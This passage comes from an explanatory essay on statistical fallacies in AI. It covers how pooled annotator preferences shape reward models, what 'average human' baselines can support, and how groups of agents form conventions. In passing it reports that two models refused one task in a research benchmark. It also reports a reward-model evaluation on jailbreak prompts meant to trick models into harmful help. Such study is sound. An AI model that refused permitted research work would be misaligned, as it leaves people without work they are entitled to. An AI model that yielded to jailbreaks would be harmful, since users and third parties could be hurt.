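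Their remedy gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. They represent each response as a point in a space of possible responses and weight it by the share of that space nearer to it than to any other response in the data. A response and its near-copy then split roughly the weight the original had alone. In the Paris test, this weighting produced about the same rewards with and without the copies. The developer still has to decide what makes two responses similar. A measure based on wording could treat "take the medicine" and "do not take the medicine" as near-duplicates.

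### What the rewards do describe

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) shows that, under the theorem's conditions, pooling annotators' preferences preserves any preference they all share. If every annotator prefers A to B, anyone who would choose B over some other response would also choose A over it. A therefore does at least as well as B against every other response and also beats B directly, so its Borda count is higher. In the paper's simulations of moving robots, all users wanted to avoid unsafe behaviour but disagreed about such things as speed. As expected from this argument, the reward model rated safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour.

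It also overrated the speed preferred by the largest group, which supplied ten times as much data as the others. Lin and Brown derive a share of the data above which the reward model learns one group's ranking in full. For the three responses in the first example, this threshold is two thirds, and it is exact because A overtakes B as soon as the first group passes it. Above that share, the reward model matches the ranking of a real group, but the minority has no influence on the order.

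Actual reward models calculate rewards from features of the text, so they can't set each response's reward independently, and changing one changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Luise Ge and co-workers that this can reverse even a unanimous preference when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Training favours weights that explain most of the comparisons, and those weights may rank two responses in the opposite order from the one every annotator chose. The proof shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. Still, a developer who relies on the reward model to preserve a safety rule that everyone accepts should test directly whether it does.

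The rewards preserve average approval as well as unanimous preferences. The equation behind the Borda result implies that they give each response's average win rate correctly for the same annotators and comparisons, apart from a small distortion if the developer penalises large rewards. These win rates are a legitimate finding about the group, and they support a rough guess about an annotator drawn at random from it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Bradley–Terry models predicted individual annotators' choices correctly 65% to 68% of the time.

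For a particular user, the guess may be systematically wrong. A member of the 45% in the first example would always choose C over A, but the rewards give this choice only a 27% chance. Collecting more comparisons from the pool would not correct this. Treating the pool's reward as the user's own would be a version of the ecological fallacy, and it is riskier if the user was never in the pool the developers recruited from.

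### Rewards with a spread

One remedy is to estimate how much opinions of a response vary. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model gives every response a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* instead of a single reward, and

chance that an annotator chooses A over B = Φ[(*μ*(A) − *μ*(B)) ÷ √(*σ*(A)² + *σ*(B)²)]

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. A divisive response can then have the same mean as a dull one but a larger spread.

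Researchers trained a distributional reward model, which assigns probabilities to ten reward levels, on a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion so that the model could not guess the criterion from the prompt. They then compared it with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data, using 187 pairs of responses to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The ordinary model preferred the harmful response in 25% of the pairs. The distributional model did so in 32% when it compared means, but in only 13% when it compared the levels near the bottom of each distribution. It was two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model in judging helpfulness.

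The improvement came from using the spread cautiously. But this spread arose from two sets of instructions, so the test is weak evidence about differences among people. Zhang and colleagues ran the more relevant test, on their divided pairs. The original method scored 0.55 and 0.57 on the two datasets, where 0.5 is guessing, and predicted annotators' choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model. Their own versions, which also use the strength of preferences, scored between 0.58 and 0.65. The best of these can help a developer find divisive responses but will miss many.

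A spread of opinions is still a property of the group. In the Condorcet cycle, a distributional model could correctly represent that opinions of all three responses vary, but this would not help a user who asked for their favourite.

### Rewards for individual users

To describe a user's preferences, a reward model needs information about that user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer it from a few of the user's own choices. One part of their system, the encoder, turns these choices into a short list of numbers, *z*, or more exactly into a probability distribution over such lists. The reward then depends on both the response and *z*:

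chance that this user chooses A over B = exp(*r*(A, *z*)) ÷ [exp(*r*(A, *z*)) + exp(*r*(B, *z*))]

The developers train both parts together on choices from many annotators. They need to know only which choices came from the same person, not anyone's age, income or nationality.

A few choices can be enough to identify a user's ranking. In the first example, a user who chooses A over C must belong to the group with the ranking A, B, C. Asking the same user to choose between B and C would reveal nothing, because everyone prefers B. Poddar and colleagues use the encoder's uncertainty to pick informative questions.

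The system assumes that a pattern among annotators, such as people who prefer A to C also preferring A to B, holds for the new user. This is again an inference from a group to an individual, but here the developer can easily check it by holding back some of the user's choices and seeing whether the system predicts them. Poddar and colleagues report that their reward models outperformed existing methods by 10% to 25% in language tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that this and similar studies simulated the disagreement using differences the researchers had defined. Real people do not fall neatly into two groups, and those whose tastes vary in less orderly ways will probably be harder to predict.

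### The sign estimator and strength of preference

Other researchers keep a single reward but want it to represent the population's average utility, meaning how much people value a response on average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how far the standard method can miss this target. Suppose that, compared with the alternative, a response is worth 1 to 70% of people and −3 to the other 30%. The average is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the alternative is better. But if each person's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model, about 53% of all choices favour the response, and it gets the higher reward. If it were worth −300 to the minority, it would still win 51% of the choices.

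A reward model can give less weight to annotators with strong preferences, because each choice counts once, however much the annotator cares. Aouad and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of the annotators' utilities. Each annotator's weight is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is their chance of choosing the first response in a pair. An undecided annotator (*p* = 0.5) has a weight of 0.25, while one who is 99% certain has a weight of about 0.01.

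The sign estimator changes how the developer measures errors. The standard method fits the probabilities of choices, while the sign estimator only maximizes how often the chosen response gets the higher reward. This recovers the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for everyone who values a response more than average, someone else values it less by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility.

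The population in their example is not symmetric. Since 53% of the choices favour the response, the sign estimator would also put it first, repeating the error. It would make the same error in the Pell Grant case, where a minority has much more at stake than the majority. The method corrects a distortion in how the standard fit combines many comparisons, but it does not help a minority with unusually strong preferences.

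The test used 200 "digital twins", personas based on participants in the Twin-2K-500 survey. GPT-4o-mini estimated each persona's preferences for 43,834 pairs of responses, and the researchers treated the personas' average utility as the truth. The standard method disagreed with this average on about 13% of the pairs and the sign estimator on just under 8%, so the estimator can work without exact symmetry. The test does not establish how well it recovers the actual participants' preferences, since language models capture little of what distinguishes one participant in that survey from another. According to the summary of a 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator*, the method also predicted preferences better than the standard one on real human feedback.

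No method can recover annotators' average utility in every population from their choices alone. In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, half the people value B above A by 3 and half value A above B by 1, so B is better by 1 on average. In another population, half value B above A by 1 and half value A above B by 3, so A is better by 1 on average. If everyone always chooses what they value more, both populations split evenly, and no amount of choice data can distinguish them. Developers would have to collect other data, such as ratings of how strongly people feel. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues propose using response times, which can make the average recoverable if a standard psychological model of decisions holds.

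### Whether Borda's compromise is fair

A developer can reply that a single model has to answer somehow, and that the Borda count is a defensible way to choose. In the first example, everyone ranks B first or second, whereas 45% of annotators rank A last. B is the better compromise, even though nobody holds the order B, A, C. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favors broadly acceptable responses and tends to rank divisive ones lower. A rule that always followed the majority could ignore the same 45% on every question.

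The Borda count has known drawbacks: it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones, it is sensitive to near-duplicates, and it gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who rank the responses A, B, C pretended to rank them A, C, B, B's average win rate would fall from 0.725 to 0.45 and A would come first. The argument for Borda also assumes an idealised procedure. A developer who uses majority labels applies Copeland's rule instead, and one whose set of responses is unbalanced applies a Borda count with arbitrary weights.

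Other methods use the same comparisons. Nash learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues also describe, sets the probability of each response so that no other policy would win more than half of the comparisons against it. The resulting policy gives each response a third of the time in the Condorcet cycle, but always gives A in the first example. If each annotator chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, Nash learning has nearly the best guarantee against a large loss of average utility among methods that use only anonymous comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) proposes training separate models for the types of annotator found in the data, then combining them to limit the largest regret of any type. Which rule is reasonable to choose depends on whether someone cares most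 about compromise, average benefit or protecting the worst-off group.

These arguments concern whether a rule treats people fairly, which is separate from whether its result describes anyone accurately. The order B, A, C may be a fair decision for the annotators in the first example, but none of them ranks the options that way. Conversely, a reward model dominated by well-off applicants could describe their preferences accurately and still be unfair to the poorer ones. A developer who calls the rewards a fair compromise therefore has to defend the voting rule and the choice of annotators, while one who says they show what a user wants has to test them against that user's choices.

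### Objections to personalised rewards

A personalised reward can pass this test and still be a bad guide to what a model should do. Halpern and colleagues mention the concern that personalisation narrows the information people receive and reinforces their existing views, which has led some researchers to call for limits on it. A reward model can easily learn that a user always prefers replies that agree with them, but following that preference would make the replies less useful as a source of information. It may also affect other people, for example when a user asks for help harassing a neighbour.

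Preferences also vary within a person. Someone may want a short answer while cooking and a long one while studying. If the system infers *z* from choices the user made while cooking, *z* will describe the user in that situation. The developer would need choices from other situations to know whether *z* describes the user in those too.

These objections are weakest for disagreements over length and formatting, which Zhang and colleagues found most often, and where one user's preference rarely harms anybody else. They are stronger for refusals and safety. A developer could therefore personalise style and keep common limits on dangerous help. Lin and Brown tried something similar in simulations by learning a separate set of skills for each kind of user and combining them for new tasks. The combined system violated the safety limits far less often than one trained on the task alone, because every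 kind of user had preferred safe behaviour. But where annotators disagree about the limits themselves, as they did over refusals in MultiPref, someone still has to choose a rule for everyone.

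## Comparisons with the "average human"

An average of human test scores can match no individual's score, just as a reward model can rank responses in an order that no annotator holds. Developers often compare an AI system with a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same test. They may then say that the system is above or below "the average human", as though they had compared it with a particular person.

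In the 1830s the Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet proposed a science of society centred on the "average man", who would be to a nation what the centre of gravity is to a body. Quetelet wanted to establish this man's height, strength and propensity to crime at every age. He knew that such figures do not apply to individuals. An insurer can calculate its profits from a mortality table, but nobody can use the table to predict when a given person will die. Yet he also treated the average man as a model of perfection, and any departure from the average as deformity or disease. He noted that physicians compare a patient with the average when they have no record of the patient's own healthy state, and that this can cause serious mistakes.

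### Daniels's search for an average man

Quetelet's average man combines the averages of many qualities. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, looked for a real person who did so among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He chose ten body measurements useful for designing clothes, and thought that measurements for cockpits or seats would have given a similar result. A man counted as average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. For nine of the ten measurements, this range included between 24% and 31% of the men. Daniels then went through the measurements in turn, keeping only the men who were average on every one so far. The last column of the table shows how many men would have remained if the measurements were unrelated, calculated from his counts for each measurement.

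| Measurement | Men average on this one | Men average on all so far | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stature | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
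| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

Body measurements are correlated, so more men remained at each step than chance would predict, but the correlations were too weak for anyone to remain at the end. Daniels also examined 100 measurements of one of the two men who had passed nine steps. Only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population.

He calls any definition of "approximately average" arbitrary, and a wider range would have included some men. The study therefore shows that people close to average in ten respects are rare, and how rare depends on the range and on the correlations between measurements. It also shows that the average may be the wrong figure even for a single measurement. Half the men would have to stoop to pass through a doorway of average height, so a designer needs the height that 95% of them do not exceed, 6 feet 1 inch.

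### Five baselines that share a name

In AI testing, the "average" may be a mean, which a few extreme scores can shift considerably. Suppose ten people take a test. If nine score 40 and one scores 100, the mean is 46, and a system that scores 45 is below average yet beats nine of the ten. If nine score 90 and one scores 10, the mean is 82, and a system that scores 85 is above average yet beats only one. The median, or middle score, is 40 in the first group and 90 in the second, so comparing each system with the median correctly shows that the first outscores most of its group and the second does not.

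Another possible baseline is the majority answer of a crowd. If three people each answer seven of ten questions correctly but miss different ones, their mean score is 70%, while their majority answers score 100%. But if 40% of people know the answer to each question and the rest all give the same wrong answer, the mean is 40% and the majority scores zero. As with pooled preferences, the majority's full set of answers may be one that nobody gave.

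A developer who tests people on several tasks can also construct an "average human" from the average score on each task. Suppose half of a group scores 90 in languages and 30 in mathematics, and the other half does the reverse. The average human then scores 60 in both. A system that scores 65 in both is above average in each subject, and its total of 130 is higher than every member's total of 120, but every member outscores it in one subject.

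A developer may also recruit several experts and keep the best attempt as the human baseline. This baseline rises with the number of recruits. The best of *n* people drawn at random ranks, on average, above *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) of the population they come from, which is the 67th percentile for two people, the 75th for three and the 91st for ten.

| Baseline | What a higher score permits one to say |
|---|---|
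| Mean score | The system beats the group's average, though possibly few of its members |
| Median person | The system beats at least half of the group |
| Majority answer | The system gets more questions right than a vote of the group |
| Average on each task, combined | The system beats the average on every task, though possibly no one person on all of them |
| Best of several experts | The system beats everyone who tried, and probably many similar experts |

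### What published baselines leave out

Most benchmarks do not compare models with humans. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 32.4% included a human baseline. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Where baselines exist, readers often cannot tell how the developers obtained them. *HumanVQA* (2026) covers 101 reports on benchmarks for models that process images. Of these, 49 give a human baseline, but only one states a time limit for participants and only one gives the screen resolution. Both could easily affect how well someone reads a small label in a photograph.

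*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues. The review found small or convenience samples, people and models answering different sets of questions, and results without any statement of uncertainty. A small sample can leave the population's average very uncertain, even when the sample average looks precise. If five people average 70 and their scores have a standard deviation of 15, a 95% confidence interval for the population's average runs from about 51 to 89. A system that scores 80 may therefore be well above the average person or somewhat below.

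McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite the same review for another problem, which is that developers may claim a model is "above human average" without defining the humans' expertise. Under their proposed standard for reports on whether models have dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, developers should describe who the human participants were, how they were recruited, what they scored, how their performance was elicited, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet it by fully describing a poor baseline.

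### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Better reporting would show which people a system has outperformed, but someone still has to decide which people to compare it with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to assess artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. It divides these abilities into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of the basic ones.

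For each faculty, testers would prepare varied tasks that isolate it, keep them private so that systems cannot have seen the answers, and have a third party check the tasks and results. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high school diploma. A system's profile would show the percentage of people it outperforms on each faculty.

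A percentile avoids the problem with means because it is based on a count of people. The system also does not have to belong to the reference population. A pocket calculator, for example, can outperform 99% of adults at multiplication. Because testers measure each faculty separately, the profile does not depend on strength in one implying strength in another.

The percentile depends on who is in the sample. Suppose 60% of a country's adults finished upper secondary school. A system that scored at the median of this group and outscored every adult outside it would be at the 70th percentile of all adults.

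Burnell and colleagues interpret a score below the median on any faculty as a significant weakness. They write that a system above the median on all ten can match "at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but it doesn't mean the system matches half the people on all ten at once. If scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, a system exactly at the median on every faculty would outperform half the sample on any one of them, but only one person in 11 on all ten. By the same calculation, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten. The other ten would each have at least one score that counts as a significant weakness in a system, much as nobody in the Air Force data had an average body.

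Burnell and colleagues say that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample. This largely holds when the comparison is with whole people rather than single faculties, because at most 1% of the sample can beat the system on each faculty, so at most 10% can beat it on at least one. Burnell and colleagues still want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from such a result, since no practical sample includes the full range of human ability.

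The faculties come from research on people. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some may not be relevant to AI, and that AI systems may have cognitive processes that humans lack. They recommend testing a whole system, including its built-in tools, instead of the model alone. With this approach, the same model can appear more intelligent when its developer adds better software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

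### Scales for the whole human population

Romero and colleagues use all living people as the reference population. They argue that a population of AI models would be too volatile for this purpose, because models improve so quickly. On their scales, the level of a question depends on the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly:

level = −log_*B*(share who would succeed)

If the base *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 1,000 can answer is at level 3.

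To build the scales, the researchers collect questions with known human success rates from school tests such as PISA and TIMSS and from tests of cognitive ability. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 capabilities and kinds of knowledge. Because the people who sat the tests do not represent the world's population, a language model also estimates the world's success rate on each question, using the test-takers' success rate, the question itself and descriptions of both groups. The estimate allows for factors such as age, access to schooling and what people forget after leaving school. Finally, the researchers adjust *B* for each dimension so that the levels are comparable. Without this step, level 3 might mean one person in 1,000 for reasoning (*B* = 10) but one in 27 for some kind of knowledge (*B* = 3).

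Romero and colleagues checked the estimates by predicting the results of whole test samples from subgroups within them. They report that the best versions had low errors and mostly preserved the order of difficulty. But nobody has given these tests to a sample of the whole world, so the final extrapolation has not been checked directly. Eriksson and colleagues found that language models understated the differences between societies in everyday norms, and the models may do the same with differences in schooling.

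The scales also describe questions, so using them to make a claim about people requires another step. Suppose each of 100 questions concerns a different town, and only that town's inhabitants, who make up 1% of the population, know the answer. Every question is at level 2. A model that answers all 100 has outperformed everyone, not just matched one person in 100, because each person can answer at most one. The level of a question would indicate a person's rank only if everyone who could answer a hard question could also answer all the easier ones.

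This affects how to read the study's finding that current AI has higher levels in knowledge than in other dimensions when compared with humans. A model may know many things that few people know, even though each is routine for some specialist. Its advantage over any one specialist is then breadth, which the level of a single question cannot measure.

### An educated adult as the standard

Some definitions of AGI require a system to match a well-educated adult. Educated adults usually know only one or two fields well, so the difficulty of this standard depends on whose scores are averaged. If the standard for a chemistry test is the average of all educated adults, it is low, since most of them have forgotten their chemistry. If the standard is the average of chemists for chemistry and of lawyers for law, the system has to match a group of specialists rather than one person, and no educated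 adult would meet the standard in every field.

Other definitions use a percentile of skilled adults, so the reference population changes with the task. If 1% of adults can translate legal documents, a system at the median of these translators does better than 99.5% of all adults. Reaching the median of skilled adults on every task would mean matching a team with one ordinary professional for each task, which is far beyond what any one of them can do. Such a definition can still be a useful threshold if it names the skilled group for each task and does not present the combined performance as one person's ability.

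### Human time as a measure of tasks

The research organisation METR uses people differently. It measures how long software tasks take skilled people, then finds how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. The fitted curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (human time ÷ horizon)^*b*]

where *b* determines how steeply success falls. With a two-hour horizon and *b* = 1, a model succeeds on 89% of tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

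Human time here measures the task. A two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks of this kind that took these people about two hours. It does not mean that the model works for two hours, since it might finish in minutes, or that it is as good as a person who has two hours. People who complete 15-minute tasks almost without fail are more reliable on them than this model, even though its horizon is eight times as long. Romero and colleagues consider this measure more meaningful than comparing benchmark scores, but note that the human sample is very specific and that the method does not extend across all cognitive abilities.

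### TasteVal's best experts

In contrast, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compare models with people directly. Their benchmark measures how well a model designs experiments in AI research and interprets the results. The model proposes experiments for eight tasks, and a separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, carries them out. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and gave them the same budgets and coding agent. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. The main result is a ratio:

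compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

with both measured at the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours on the processor to reach a score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, then, it needed less than half the computing time of the best recruited expert. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its interval extends down to 0.76, so it may be less efficient than the baseline. (Both models refused one of the eight tasks.)

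The baseline is harder to beat than a typical expert, because the benchmark averages a model's six runs on each task but takes only the best human attempt. It is still modest, though. If each expert attempted one task, there were three experts per task on average, and the best of three is typically at about the 75th percentile of such experts. The baseline may also combine the work of eight different people. The result therefore supports the claim that Opus 5.5 designs experiments more efficiently than strong experts on tasks like these. It does not show that the model beats the best researchers in the field, or that it chooses worthwhile problems, since TasteVal supplies the problem.

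### From a score to a job

An above-average score is weak evidence that a system can replace a worker, even when the test resembles the work. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 90% of the time checking invoices and 10% settling disputes with suppliers, and scores 85 on both. A system that scores 98 on invoices and 5 on disputes has a higher weighted average, 88.7, but the firm still needs somebody to settle the disputes.

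The reverse inference can also fail. If the firm employs ten such bookkeepers, one of them could settle all the disputes while the system checks the invoices. The firm might then need far fewer bookkeepers, even though the system could not do any one bookkeeper's whole job. To conclude from this limitation that all ten jobs are safe would be an atomistic fallacy, because the number of jobs depends on how the firm divides the work among its staff.

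*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a job, building AI agents for businesses as an applied scientist would. The model questions a simulated customer about the requirements, explores the company's data, and builds and tests an agent, which then faces cases it has not seen. The score for each case is the lowest from three independent attempts at building the agent, so a model must be consistent to score well. The best result was 59.1%, by Claude Opus 5 in the coding tool Claude Code. In another setup, the same model scored 97% on building an agent to review invoices and 2% on building one to serve bank customers.

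An employer who saw only the invoice result would overestimate what the model could do for a bank. But the gap does not by itself show that the model has an unusual mix of abilities, because every model did poorly on the banking task. Human applied scientists might also find it much harder than the invoice task. Researchers would have to give people the same tasks and compare their pattern of results with the model's to tell whether the model's abilities are unusually uneven or the tasks differ in difficulty.

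An above-average total is even weaker evidence that a system has a person's mix of abilities, because abilities that go together in people may not go together in a model. Burnell and colleagues score ten faculties separately, but they do not consider even those scores a substitute for testing a system on the actual work before deployment.

### Whether a rough average is enough

Someone who only wants to track progress can reply that a baseline need not be exact or describe any actual person. Units of measurement are often conventional. Romero and colleagues mention horsepower, which can be used to compare a mill with a light bulb. A 100-horsepower engine need not resemble 100 horses in anything but power. Similarly, if a system's score on a fixed test rises from 30 to 60, it has improved on that test regardless of how people score.

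This defence works for METR's trend if the errors in human time are proportional. Suppose the people METR timed were twice as slow as typical engineers on every task. Every horizon would then be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be correct. If they were twice as slow on one-hour tasks but eight times as slow on 16-hour tasks, the doubling time would be too short. Models that progressed from one-hour to 16-hour tasks would appear to go from two hours to 128, which is six doublings instead of four. If this took 28 months, the apparent doubling time would be under five months instead of seven.

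Jaffe and Sherburn warn that their experts' skill can affect both the multipliers and how fast they appear to grow. The growth rate also depends on the measure used. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, whereas their final scores relative to the expert have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They describe this substitution as naive, and it assumes that the trend continues and that their tasks represent research at the leading laboratories.

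A rough human average also makes it hard to date when a system overtook people. Developers replace benchmarks that have become too easy, and a human score on the old version does not carry over to the new one. Even on an unchanged test, an error in the baseline shifts the date. If systems gain two points a month and the baseline could be off by nine points either way, the date could be off by four and a half months either way.

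## From one agent to a group of agents

The bookkeeping firm could not learn the fate of ten jobs by looking at one, but claims about AI often generalize from one case to a group in this way. Developers mostly test a model in one conversation at a time, then use the result to describe thousands of copies, interacting agents, or language models in general. Without further justification, this is the atomistic fallacy. If the copies work separately, the justification has to show how often they fail and whether they fail together. If they interact, it also has to show how each responds to what the others do.

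### Conventions that no single agent prefers

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. All the agents in a group ran on the same model. At each step the program paired two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent could see its last five interactions, but its prompt did not mention a group or a change of partners, and nothing rewarded agreement across the group.

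With all four models tested, the groups came to use a single letter. That alone is no surprise, since researchers already knew that payoffs for matching produce conventions, as *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out. The more interesting result concerns which letter wins. The researchers cut the list to Q and M and asked for each model's first choice thousands of times, with an empty memory. No model had a statistically detectable preference. They then ran 40 groups of each:

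| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Groups settling on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

If anything, single Llama 3 agents leaned towards Q, yet every group chose M. The result for Claude is weaker, because 40 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

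For Llama 3.1, the researchers traced the bias through an agent's first three interactions. After the first, an agent that matched its partner nearly always repeats its letter, and one that did not match nearly always switches to its partner's letter. These reactions roughly cancel, so the average chance of choosing M in the second interaction is 48.7%, still indistinguishable from 50%.

In the third interaction they no longer cancel out. An agent that has failed twice, having switched letters in between, goes back to M 84.8% of the time if it played M and then Q, but goes back to Q only 45.1% of the time if it played Q and then M. A model with no leaning would return to its first letter equally often in both cases. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of playing M is now 56.3%.

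The game then enlarges this lead. If 56.3% of agents choose M and the rest choose Q, random pairs match on M 32% of the time (0.563²) and on Q 19% of the time (0.437²), so 62% of successful matches are on M. Agents repeat choices that succeeded, so their memories fill with M and Q disappears.

The bias therefore comes from how the single model responds to certain histories, which a test with an empty memory cannot detect. A fuller test can detect it by covering every possible history. With two words and a memory of five interactions, there are 1,365, including the shorter histories at the start. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured the model's response to each history and used these measurements to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched groups of actual models. An inference from one agent to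 a group can succeed if the researcher knows how the agent reacts to others and works out what happens when many agents react that way.

### Size, connections and stubborn minorities

These simulations covered four models and eleven pairs of words. Interaction strengthened some of the single agents' preferences, reversed a few, and created new ones where there had been none. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies, but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

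The number of agents also mattered. As groups of GPT-4o agents grew, the share of groups settling on "African" over "White" rose from 63% to 100%. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold was two agents for one combination of model and words and about 10,000 for another. A trial with 24 agents can therefore make an outcome look like chance when it would be certain in a larger deployment. But in the simulated societies of *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), enlarging the wider population left the main relationships largely intact, while changing the number of immediate partners altered how agents' expectations related to their behaviour.

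Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, varied which agents could meet. They ran 432 naming games with Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 16 agents, each with three neighbours. The agents' first choices among ten letters were close to uniform. Centralised networks kept more competing letters than decentralised ones and tended to settle into local conventions instead of a common one. A longer memory made centralised networks settle sooner but slowed decentralised ones. The model and its instructions were the same throughout, so testing one agent could not have revealed the differences between networks.

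Such a test also does not show how many compromised agents a group can withstand. Flint Ashery and her co-authors exposed groups that had settled on one letter to agents that always played the other. In a Llama 3 group of 48, one such agent was enough to overturn Q, but overturning M took six. In Llama 2 groups of 24, it took 11 or 16, depending on the letter.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the experiment's code favours the last matched word, which makes agreement trivial, and that the models may know the game from their training data. When they described the game to 14 models, most recognised it as a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is best. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer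 that the models they asked all assumed a single opponent. They add that neither objection explains why groups favour one letter, or why Llama 3.1 groups abandon Q unprompted once it is established. The reply is convincing on the bias. The criticism does count against using such groups to explain how human conventions arise, but a developer has to deal with a group's bias regardless of where the agents learned the game.

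### An election with matched groups

Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *To Mask or to Mirror*, compared groups of agents with groups of people. They recruited 748 people for a survival exercise called Lost at Sea. In groups of four, participants held a discussion, rated their own willingness to lead, and elected one of the two most willing members. In 88 groups, members saw one another's names and genders, and in the other 99 they saw only animal aliases. Men made up half of each group and did no better at the task than the others, but 64% of the leaders elected under real identities were men. The gap between the leader's score and the best member's was 15%.

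The researchers then gave language models the participants' profiles and had them nominate and vote. When identities were visible, groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents often elected the same leaders as the people had and reproduced their biases. Groups of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents matched the people less but had a gap of only 2%. Agents playing men rated themselves more willing to lead, as the men had, but Claude's groups still elected nearly the best member. A small gap can also arise when members differ little in skill, so it does not prove good judgment. The agents read transcripts of the human discussions instead of holding their own, so the experiment tests how their votes combine but not how they would influence one another.

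### Why copies make a poor jury

To catch mistakes, developers also ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 supports this if voters are right more often than not and err independently. Eleven independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 92% of the time.

Copies of one model generate their answers separately, but the same questions are hard for all of them. Suppose each copy is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is again 70%. The majority of eleven copies will be right on practically all of the easier questions and wrong on practically all of the harder ones, so its accuracy is 75%, and a thousand copies would do no better. Voting can even lower accuracy. If each copy is right 95% of the time on 60% of the questions and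 32.5% of the time on the others, it still averages 70%, but a majority vote among many copies scores 60%.

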